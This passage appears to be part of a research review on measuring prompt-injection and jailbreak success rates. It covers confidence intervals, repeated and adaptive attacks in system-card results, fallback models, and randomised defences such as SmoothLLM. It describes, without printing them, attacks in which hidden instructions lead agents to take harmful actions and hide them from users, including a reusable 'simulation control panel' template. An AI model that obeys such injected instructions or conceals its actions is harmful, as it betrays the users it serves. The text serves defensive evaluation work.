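| 30 | 10% | 6.6% to 13.4% | 6.8% to 14.0% |

With no successes, the exact interval's upper limit is 1.2%. The rule of three gives a slightly lower limit, 1%, because it allows a 5% chance of error at the upper end, while the exact interval allows 2.5%.

The usual error bar works well enough for an attack success rate of 10% but is useless for a strong defence. If the true rate is 0.1%, about 74% of tests with 300 attempts will have no successes, giving a measured rate of zero and an error bar of zero width.

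Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which is approximate, or a Bayesian interval, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For a security claim, though, an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

Intervals are also a useful check on rankings. Three of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tried on Vicuna each succeeded on 32% to 34% of the 50 requests, as judged by Qwen3. The exact interval for 34% runs from 21% to 49%, so these results don't establish which of the three is most effective. The researchers claim no statistical significance for any of their differences. However, sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between 96.0% and 2.7%.

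### Many answers to few requests

These intervals all assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose that a tenth of all harmful requests always succeed against a model and the rest never do. A tester picks ten requests at random and makes 100 attempts at each. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten is one that succeeds, in which case all 1,000 attempts fail. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.3%, although the true average success rate is 10%.

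The tester effectively has ten observations, not 1,000. With ten requests and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the share of vulnerable requests is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how much repetition helps. With n requests and K answers to each, the variance of the average success rate is

(V + W/K) / n,

where V is the variance in success probability between requests and W is the average variance between answers to the same request. Collecting more answers reduces only the W part. In the example W is zero, so the last 99 answers to each request add nothing. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, W is twice V, and even unlimited answers would remove only two-thirds of the variance. Adding requests reduces both parts.

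Miller also measured the effect of ignoring such groups in ordinary question-and-answer tests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, treating the questions as independent gave a standard error about a third of the correct one, as if the test had about nine times as much data.

A simple remedy is to calculate one result for each request, such as whether any of k attempts succeeded, and base the interval on the number of requests. Another is bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws whole requests at random from the results, with replacement, and recalculates the rate each time to see how much it varies. *MemForm* (2026), which tests attacks on the memory of AI agents, bootstraps whole test cases because its cases come from shared families and their individual queries aren't independent. Bootstrapping can't help when every attempt failed, because every redrawn sample will also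 have no successes.

The number of requests needs to be clear because the width of a confidence interval depends on it. Monteuuis and colleagues' appendix bases its intervals on 1,000 prompts with five runs each, or 5,000 results, but their discussion of random seeds refers to a set of ten prompts. If ten is correct, there were only 50 results and the intervals are about ten times too narrow. Even intervals calculated from 50 results would be too narrow if the five runs of each prompt tended to agree.

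A large number of tests can also cover few kinds of attack. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which trains models to ignore instructions hidden in documents, gives exact confidence intervals for its main results. In a further test with about 11,000 articles, the hidden instruction succeeded 52.9% of the time against an ordinary Llama model and 0.0% against the defended one. If 0.0% means no successes, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.03% on the success rate. But every attack had the same goal, to make the answer begin with "Hacked", so the bound is little evidence of how well the defense works against attacks with other goals.

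Whether to count attempts or requests therefore depends on the claim. Estimating how often one particular request succeeds requires many attempts at that request, while a claim about harmful requests in general requires many different requests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction. According to Executive Gov's summary, it separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

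Testing two models on the same requests compares them more precisely than testing each on different requests, without requiring more tests. Miller recommends calculating the difference between the models on each request and then averaging. Requests that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels out. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, this halves the variance of the estimated difference.

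### What a report needs to state

There is no settled standard for reporting these rates. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on a draft guide, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A usable result based on the advice in these papers might read like this invented one.

> The testers drew 300 requests at random from a published set and sent each one, unaltered, five times in separate conversations. They made all five attempts even if an earlier one had succeeded. They used the March version of the model at a temperature of 1, with its classifiers switched on. An attempt counted as a success if the answer gave correct and specific help with the request. Two people read every answer that the automated judge flagged and a random sample of 500 that it did not flag. At least one attempt succeeded for 12 of the 300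 requests (4.0%, exact 95% confidence interval 2.1% to 6.9%).

The testers use the 500 unflagged answers to estimate how many successes the judge missed. The interval accounts for chance in which requests the testers drew and which answers the model sampled, but not for mistakes by the judge or a better attack that nobody tried. If the testers had used an attack, they would also need to describe what the attacker could see and change, and any extra models the attack used. They would need to run the unaltered requests the same number of times for comparison.

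Monteuuis and colleagues suggest a shorter list. The essential items are the judge's temperature and the number of agreeing verdicts required, both while searching for a jailbreak and in the final test. They consider the temperature of the model under attack optional because it didn't change how the attacks ranked. But it moved success rates by up to 18 percentage points, so any claim about how safe a model is should include it. Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results. A request that succeeds on one attempt in ten at the normal temperature may never succeed at temperature zero, so the test would miss a failure that users could encounter.

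The most useful addition would be the result of every attempt, labelled by request and wording. Anyone could then calculate the other versions of the success rate, compare two models request by request, or forecast the success rate for a larger attack budget. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments partly because the logs from earlier experiments were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

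## How do current models fare when attackers retry and adapt?

An attacker who targets AI agents can make many attempts with little more effort than one takes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of emailing a hidden instruction to a thousand inboxes. The attacker gets another attempt each time an agent reads the instruction while summarising one of those inboxes.

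The card, published on September 1, reports how often indirect prompt injections succeed on one attempt and on several. These tests use *scenarios* in place of requests. A scenario specifies the agent's task, where the attacker can insert text, and the harmful action the attacker wants. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
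|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark and ran the tests. Among models from companies other than Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is slightly uneven because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their general misuse classifiers on but their specific protections against prompt injection off. It appears to have tested the other models through their public services, which may or may not include such protections.

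Fable 5.1's single-attempt success rate comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.02% to 0.16%. That interval is too narrow if runs of the same attack tend to have the same outcome. Most of the successes came when the agent was operating a computer through its screen. In that setting, the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for agents using other tools.

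### Where the attacks come from

Gray Swan collects its attacks in public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Its co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were among the targets, and of the British and American government institutes that test AI.

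In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled the text of a marketing email. The attack succeeded only if the assistant marked a message about a critical deadline as read and left it out of the summary. This was one of 32 scenarios, out of 41, in which the agent had to take a harmful action and give no hint of it in its final answer to the user. The other nine required only one of the two. The competition favoured attackers in other ways, since they could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger.

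Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The share of attempts that worked ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts. The researchers had removed identical texts, so participants were finding, at a fairly steady rate, new wordings that worked. Many of these wordings closely resembled one another, though. One template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with minimal changes.

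Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Many attacks also failed when rerun on the same model they had beaten, which is expected when answers vary between samples.

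Gray Swan has kept repeating the exercise, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. For the benchmark in Anthropic's September card, Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from the first half of 2026 that worked on many models. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in those rounds, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals.

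The benchmark tests retrying but not adapting. It runs a fixed set of attacks, written for older models, on a newer one. A person attacking Fable 5.1 directly could study its answers and write more effective attacks.

### Opus 5 in July and in September

Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and 4.8% in September. Fable 5's figure rose from 2.8% to 6.5% over the same period. Both more than doubled, by nearly the same factor, so the cause is probably the test rather than a change in either model.

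Anthropic had changed the test in two ways. It stopped reporting results for some older models that had been targets in recent competitions, which let it add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. It also began requiring outside testers to leave its misuse classifiers on. When one of these classifiers flags a prompt as possibly related to cyberattacks, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of the newer model. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

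Anthropic argues that fallbacks did not make its models easier to attack on this benchmark. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 1.13% of the time when a fallback model answered and 1.43% when Fable 5 did. But fallbacks happened mostly in coding scenarios, and at least for Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded much less often in coding than in computer use. A fallback model that was easier to attack could therefore have produced the same numbers because it faced easier scenarios. In July, Opus 4.8 had the worst result of the three models, 5.5% after 15 attempts, so it may account for part of the rise. The new attacks probably account for the rest.

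Opus 4.5 has at least three single-attempt attack success rates, depending on the test. The rate was 0.5% in the competition, which counts every attempt, including clumsy ones. It was 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked on some model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a rate of 4.7% on an older Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks.

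On that older benchmark, attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every case had been equally hard, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would have led to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The gap between predicted and actual rates is small at ten attempts and large at 100, so a test with 15 attempts reveals little about how unevenly the risk is spread.

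### Two hundred attempts at each scenario

Anthropic's coding test allows many more attempts, 200 per scenario. It uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then ran Shade, without further training, against the newer models in the same scenarios.

These results were measured with Anthropic's injection detectors on. The detectors inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page or file, before the model acts on it. All four models were set to reason before answering, which Anthropic calls thinking. The last column applies the retry formula to the average success rate.

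| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Prediction if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 39 |
| Fable 5 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 22 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 7 |

Shade broke nearly half of the scenarios against Fable 5.1. The 2.05% rate alone could make the model look fairly safe, while putting that rate into the retry formula would wrongly predict that nearly all of the scenarios would break.

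The formula fails because it uses an average rate, while the risk differs between scenarios. A rate of 2.05% over 8,000 attempts is about 164 successes, all of which fell in 18 scenarios. Those scenarios averaged about nine successes each, or about 4.6% of attempts. The other 22 scenarios had none. Opus 5's 31 or so successes fell in 11 scenarios, at about three each.

Some scenarios are presumably harder than others. Shade may also have sometimes found a text that worked and then tried several close variants, so that its successes came in clusters. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a record of every attempt, and the card gives only totals.

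The unbroken scenarios are not necessarily safe either. By the rule of three, 200 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt. At that rate, another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

### When a weaker model answers

Without the detectors, Shade succeeded on 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 and broke 31 scenarios. It succeeded on only 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 and broke 27 scenarios, even though Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 on the benchmark.

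Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 came from the fallback to Opus 4.8. The cyberattack classifier kept flagging the coding tasks, so Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the prompts that were sent to Fable 5.1 and received a valid response. Shade succeeded on 9.77% of the prompts Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

So this part of the card mostly measures Opus 4.8. All 369 attempts against Fable 5.1 alone failed, but this doesn't show that the model is immune. The result still allows a success rate of up to about 0.8%, and the classifier decided which attempts reached the model, so these may have been the milder ones. The distinction between the two models hardly matters to customers, who buy the whole system. A safeguard against one kind of misuse made that system more vulnerable to another. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

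### A better attacker

Gray Swan also trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios with the same number of attempts. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken.

| Model | Without detectors | With detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 | 34.09%, 39 of 40 |
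| Opus 5 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

With detectors on, the rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.39% to 18.21%, a roughly 47-fold increase, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 11 to all 40. The model was the same in both tests. A growth curve fitted to the older attacker's results could not have predicted this increase.

The detectors stopped four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Opus 5, but they did not fully protect any scenario. At a success rate of 18%, an attacker needs between five and six attempts on average, instead of one or two. This is a real obstacle for an attacker who has only one attempt, but it hardly hinders one who has 200.

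The rankings also changed. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but less safe against the new one. With detectors on, the new attacker succeeded in the smallest share of attempts against Fable 5.1 and in the fewest scenarios against Sonnet 5, by a margin of one scenario. Without detectors, all successful attacks on Fable 5.1 again came from answers by the fallback model. The new attacker failed on all 2,826 attempts that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which puts the upper bound on the attacker's success rate for such attempts near 0.1%.

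Anthropic considers this test "highly permissive" because the attacker trained on the exact scenarios in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. This argument works well for an agent that a company has built for itself, but less well for a coding tool on general sale, since an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it in private. Anthropic plans to make the stronger attacker its main coding test from now on.

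Published defences have fared no better against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Attack success rates were close to zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences. The researchers adapted their methods to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Dziemian and colleagues cite this result as a reason to keep collecting new attacks, since a fixed test soon goes out of date.

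### Computer and browser use

Shade did much worse against agents that operate a computer through its screen. It again had 200 attempts per scenario, this time across 14 scenarios. These results are without detectors.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Opus 5, thinking on | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, thinking off | 3.57% | 4 of 14 |
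| Sonnet 5, thinking on | 2.25% | 4 of 14 |
| Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 |

Fable 5.1's rate comes from two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts, one of them through the fallback model. Five attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking on, all in one scenario. Attacks therefore succeeded less often per attempt against Fable 5.1, but in fewer scenarios against Opus 5. Anthropic points out that differences between rates this low can't be distinguished from noise. The detectors added little protection for most models. With thinking off, Opus 5 was successfully attacked in one more scenario when the detectors were on, probably by chance.

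These results look like a large improvement on early 2026. VentureBeat reported computer-use figures from Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test was probably the same size. If the attacker was also similar, the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeds without safeguards has dropped from 11 to 2 in seven months. There is reason for caution, however, because the newer results also come from the older version of Shade, which made some models look much stronger than they were in the coding tests. The card gives no computer-use results for the stronger version.

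Earlier cards also labelled some runs of Claude 5 models as having thinking off when, as Gray Swan found, the models had used it. The September card corrects this error. Whether thinking is on can make a large difference, as Opus 5's rates of 0.18% and 3.57% show.

Anthropic built its own test for agents that use a web browser, with 110 environments and ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 attempts on Fable 5.1 (2.64%) succeeded, across ten of the environments. Twenty-one of the successes came through fallback models, nearly all through Opus 4.8.

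"Auto mode" combines the injection detectors with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past checks on both what the agent reads and what it does. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also had no failures, and Fable 5 had one.

Each environment got ten attempts, so if we count environments instead of attempts, up to 2.7% of similar environments could still be vulnerable. The test also reused attacks that red-teamers had developed against a different model, Claude Opus 4.7.

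A July headline in The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, after no attack worked in any of 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, the failure rate in scenarios like these could still be as high as 2.3%, and the test did not cover methods that nobody had yet tried.

### Automated jailbreaks

In all of these tests, the attacker is a third party who hides text in something the agent reads. Results are similar when the attacker is the user. In the independent red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, fixed disguises almost never worked, but the study also used automated methods that revise a prompt based on the model's answers. It concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained pressure of this kind.

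The study drew on a list of 7,826 harmful requests. It ran only part of one iterative attack against Fable 5, so the result is a lower bound on what the full attack could do.

A later extension of the study added Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewording, written without feedback, worked on that model almost as often as a full search through many rewordings. The two rates were within one percentage point of each other only for this model. For the three Claude models, single rewordings worked between 0.7% and 9.5% of the time. Fixed disguises and persuasive rewordings both take one attempt, so a developer who had tested only the disguises would have underestimated the risk even from attackers who never retry.

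### Other companies and newer models

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol count single attempts. In an August 2026 update, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol against indirect attacks, which succeeded 3.32% and 2.94% of the time.

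An attacker who tries each of OpenAI's indirect test cases 15 times could succeed on 3.77% to 44% of them, depending on how evenly the risk is spread across the cases. OpenAI's attacks also differ from Gray Swan's, so the 3.77% can't be compared with Fable 5.1's 0.1%.

OpenAI describes the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than Sol, including over longer exchanges. This claim is about users who try to misuse the model, and it may not hold for instructions hidden in documents. GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced GPT-6 Astra.

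Google published less about Gemini 3. VentureBeat found that the launch materials described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number. PromptArmor, an outside company that sells protection against such attacks, built *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model has done well on other benchmarks, but those may not have included the kind of attack that works on it.

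Anthropic's September card also describes the previous model, because the company released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The card's rates can't be assumed to apply to the new model. Even if Fable 5.2 is harder to attack, its results as an agent will depend on how often its classifiers pass a task to an older model, and on which model that is.

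## Does adding or removing randomness make a model harder to attack?

If a language model samples a new answer each time, an attacker gets another chance by sending the same prompt again. A developer could remove the randomness, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer, or add more by randomly altering each prompt to try to disrupt any trick it contains. Both changes stop some attacks, but neither offers much protection against an attacker who can keep rewording a request.

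### Removing randomness

Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always taking the top-scoring token. Another way is to calculate the random seed from the prompt, so that identical prompts get identical draws. Both methods need software that does its arithmetic the same way in every batch.

An attacker can beat a defence that makes fresh random draws by repeating the same attack. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this weakness the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. Suppose two defences each have a 99% chance of stopping a particular attack once. By the retry formula, the chance of stopping it 100 times in a row is only 37% for a defence that makes fresh draws each time, but still 99% for one that makes its draws once and keeps them, because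 every repeat has the same result as the first attempt.

They confirmed this with a classifier for small photographs. In every setting they tried, an attacker who kept resubmitting the same image reduced the accuracy of the version with fresh noise but not of the version with fixed noise.

Fixing the random draws doesn't stop an attacker from rewording the request, though. Suppose a request can be worded in many ways, and each wording has a 0.1% chance of success when the system makes its random draws.

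| What the attacker does | Fresh draws every time | Draws fixed by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats one wording 1,000 times | 63% | 0.1% |
| Tries 1,000 wordings once each | 63% | 63% |
| Reuses a wording that has worked once | 0.1% per attempt | 100% |

When the random draws are fixed, each wording either always works or never does, so the attacker's chances depend entirely on which wordings they try. A disadvantage for the defender is that an attacker who finds a working wording can rely on it every time until the developer changes something.

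Greedy decoding makes a model somewhat harder to attack than a fixed seed does. It always picks the most likely token, so a wording that would succeed once in 1,000 attempts with random sampling will usually fail every time. The attacker has to find a wording for which the most likely tokens form a harmful answer. This may be why Best-of-N Jailbreaking worked less well at temperature zero, although it still worked.

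Fixed draws also don't help much when an attacker emails one hidden instruction to a thousand inboxes, because each inbox contains different messages, so each agent processes a different prompt.

### Randomised smoothing

The case for adding randomness comes from image recognition, where an attacker can change a picture too slightly for a person to notice and still make a classifier mislabel it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection random noise can give. Their system adds noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no change to the image smaller than

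R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the most likely label. Here p_A is the probability of that label on a noisy copy and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 90% becomes about 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. With σ at 0.5 and those two probabilities, R is 0.64. To give a sense of scale, a change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or shift 1,000 pixels by about 3% each.

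The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Unusually, it assumes nothing about the classifier. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, 49% of the smoothed classifier's answers were both correct and provably safe from changes smaller than 0.5. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 67%. For changes of up to 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

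The theorem concerns the label that would win with unlimited copies. A real system can only estimate that label from a limited number, so it has a small chance of error each time it runs.

### When noise only hides a weakness

Many researchers added randomness without any such proof. Their defences often did well in tests because the usual attacks follow a gradient, a calculation of which small changes to an image will most increase the classifier's error. When a defence makes random changes, the gradient differs between runs, so the gradient from a single run may mislead the attacker.

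Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, overcame this by averaging. If t is a random alteration and f is the classifier, then

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

so the average of the gradients from many runs points in the right direction for the defence as a whole. The attacker needs to know the distribution of the alterations, but not the particular ones the defender will draw.

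*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on gradients that were hard for an attacker to follow, because of randomness or for other reasons. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One of the defences randomly transformed each image, which its paper had said made the network "much more robust", but its accuracy fell to 0% under the new attack. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers proposing a randomised defence now have to check that its success doesn't come from hard-to-follow gradients.

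Lucas and colleagues later tested whether randomness made three image defences more robust. They replaced the random noise with fixed noise and attacked both versions. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once each decision used about five noisy copies of the image. For a second defence, their robustness was nearly identical.

The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three were enough to match fresh noise. DiffPure is at least a partial exception to Lucas and colleagues' recommendation to avoid randomness whenever possible.

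Cohen and colleagues' proof also no longer applies if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it, because the attacker can then design an image to fool the model on those particular draws.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted smoothing to language models. The defence has four steps:

1. The system makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each.
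2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless, and the majority decides the outcome.
4. The system returns an answer from the majority side, chosen at random.

SmoothLLM mainly targeted GCG, an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of apparent gibberish to a request. Such strings are fragile, and replacing characters in more than six copies of the request cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to less than 1% on both. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, which writes ordinary sentences, and only halved its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

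The certificate for SmoothLLM assumes that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. If α is the probability that a random alteration changes at least k characters of the string, then

P(the defence holds) = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

The probability that at least half of the copies resist follows the ordinary binomial formula. In Robey and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, of which 95 were the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the attack string. If the attack fails once k characters of the string have changed, each copy resists with probability 99% when k is 5, but only 78% when k is 8.

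### Nine copies, 100 attempts

Suppose that each of nine copies resists an attack with probability 0.8. The majority resists 98.0% of the time, which sounds like a strong guarantee. But if an attacker submits the same attack 100 times and the system makes fresh alterations each time, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.980^100 ≈ 86%.

The certificate is correct for each of those 100 attempts, but it covers only a single query. To support a claim about an attacker who can send many queries, it must also state how many, and the bound must be small enough to allow for that number.

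Using more copies can provide that smaller bound. The table also includes an attack that each copy resists only 40% of the time.

| Copies | Majority resists, 80% per copy | Chance of a success in 100 attempts, 80% per copy | Majority resists, 40% per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | almost 100% | 40% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 86% | 27% |
| 31 | 99.99% | 0.9% | 13% |
| 51 | 99.9999% | 0.008% | 7% |

With 31 copies, the defence would meet the standard promised for Selvi's application, which is at most a 1% chance of a successful attack within 100 attempts. With 51 copies, the chance would stay below 1% even over 10,000 attempts. Protection grows much faster than the number of copies, as long as most copies resist.

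In the last column they don't, and each extra pair of copies makes the defence weaker, because a majority vote amplifies whichever result is more likely. An attacker can therefore search for a wording that gets past more than half of the copies. To rule this out, the defender needs a lower limit on α that holds for every wording an attacker might use.

A defender who derived the alterations from the prompt with a secret key would stop only exact retries. Adding a space to the prompt would produce a new set of alterations, so an attacker who tried 100 trivially different versions would still have about an 86% chance of success.

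### Attacks that survive a few changes

Real attack strings don't stop working abruptly at k changes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* measured how GCG's success on Llama 2 fell as more characters changed, and fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The curve falls steeply but levels off at 1.3%, so some attacks survive no matter how many characters change. The paper therefore allows a small probability ε that an attack survives k or more changes. With ε set at 5%, it recommends k = 6 and ten copies to guarantee a 95% chance of stopping an attack.

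The paper's formula implies much better protection than 95%. Each copy resists with probability of at least 93%, so ten copies would lose the vote only about twice in 100,000 attempts. That failure rate seems implausibly low, probably because of how the paper estimates ε. The certificate requires each attack string to survive at most 5% of alterations, but the curve is an average over many strings. If one string in 20 survives every alteration and the others survive none, the average is still 5%, but an attacker who finds that one string beats the vote every time, no matter how many copies the system uses.

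Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step. Their system damages each copy by changing characters or words, then repairs it with a spelling check, paraphrase or similar operation before the model answers. The model was never trained on damaged text, so repairing it should make the answers more predictable. To guarantee a failure rate of at most ε with N copies, each copy has to draw a refusal with probability of at least

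α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but for nine copies that each resist 80% of the time, it guarantees only 80% resistance overall, while the exact binomial probability is 98%. The more serious limitation is that nothing guarantees α will be as high as 80% for a new attack.

They compared their defence with SmoothLLM and with erase-and-check, which deletes growing amounts of text from the end of a prompt and blocks the prompt if a filter flags any shortened version. The table shows results for Vicuna. In the second column, the researchers ran PAIR against the undefended model and then replayed its prompts against the defended system. In the third, they ran PAIR directly against the defended system.

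| Defence | Replayed PAIR succeeds | Adaptive PAIR succeeds | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% | 12% | 19.3% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 20% | 22% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-rectify stopped most PAIR attacks and had little effect on ordinary users. But AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, still succeeded on 38% of requests to Vicuna and 31% of requests to GPT-3.5. The condition for the guarantee in the paper's title must not have held for many of the requests where the attack succeeded.

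Adapting PAIR to each defence made only a small difference. But PAIR writes its prompts by trial and error, and a stronger attacker might gain more from knowing the defence.

### A proof that covers two tokens

Stronger attackers seem to struggle with randomised defences, but this is weak evidence that the defences are secure. Chen and colleagues built an attack that adds 20 tokens to a request and optimises them against the whole defended system. They tested it against four deterministic defences on three models, and the refusal rate fell to zero in every case but one, where it was 2%. Among the randomised defences, SmoothLLM still refused 62 to 68% of requests under the same attack, and two defences that randomly mask or replace tokens refused 80 to 88%.

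Chen and colleagues expect that some additions to a request would defeat the randomised defences, because twenty tokens are enough to change what the request appears to mean. They expect that the noise kept their attack from finding these additions, so they don't conclude that randomness makes a model safer. Athalye and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers.

A certificate avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the best attack. Chen and colleagues calculated certificates for safety detectors that read many altered copies of a prompt. Their masking version hides each token with probability β. Suppose the attacker replaces d tokens. A copy of the new prompt is certain to look like a copy of the original only if the system happens to hide all d of them, which has probability β^d. If the detector flags a share p_A of the original's copies, the share it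 flags after the attack is at least

p_A − (1 − β^d).

If β is 0.1 and the detector flags every copy of the original prompt, it is guaranteed to flag at least 10% of copies after one token is changed, 1% after two and 0.01% after four. The system can therefore be proven to withstand four changed tokens only if it blocks a prompt when as few as one copy in 10,000 is flagged.

Chen and colleagues set their threshold even lower, at 0.0046%. At that threshold, the average certificate for a detector based on GPT-4o covered two changed tokens, or nearly four changed characters for a version of SmoothLLM. When they tested a 10% threshold on some of their settings, the average for both token methods fell to zero.

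The method also takes a lot of computation. Each certificate required a million altered copies of a prompt, and a detector in everyday use would need tens of thousands just to tell whether a prompt was above such a low threshold.

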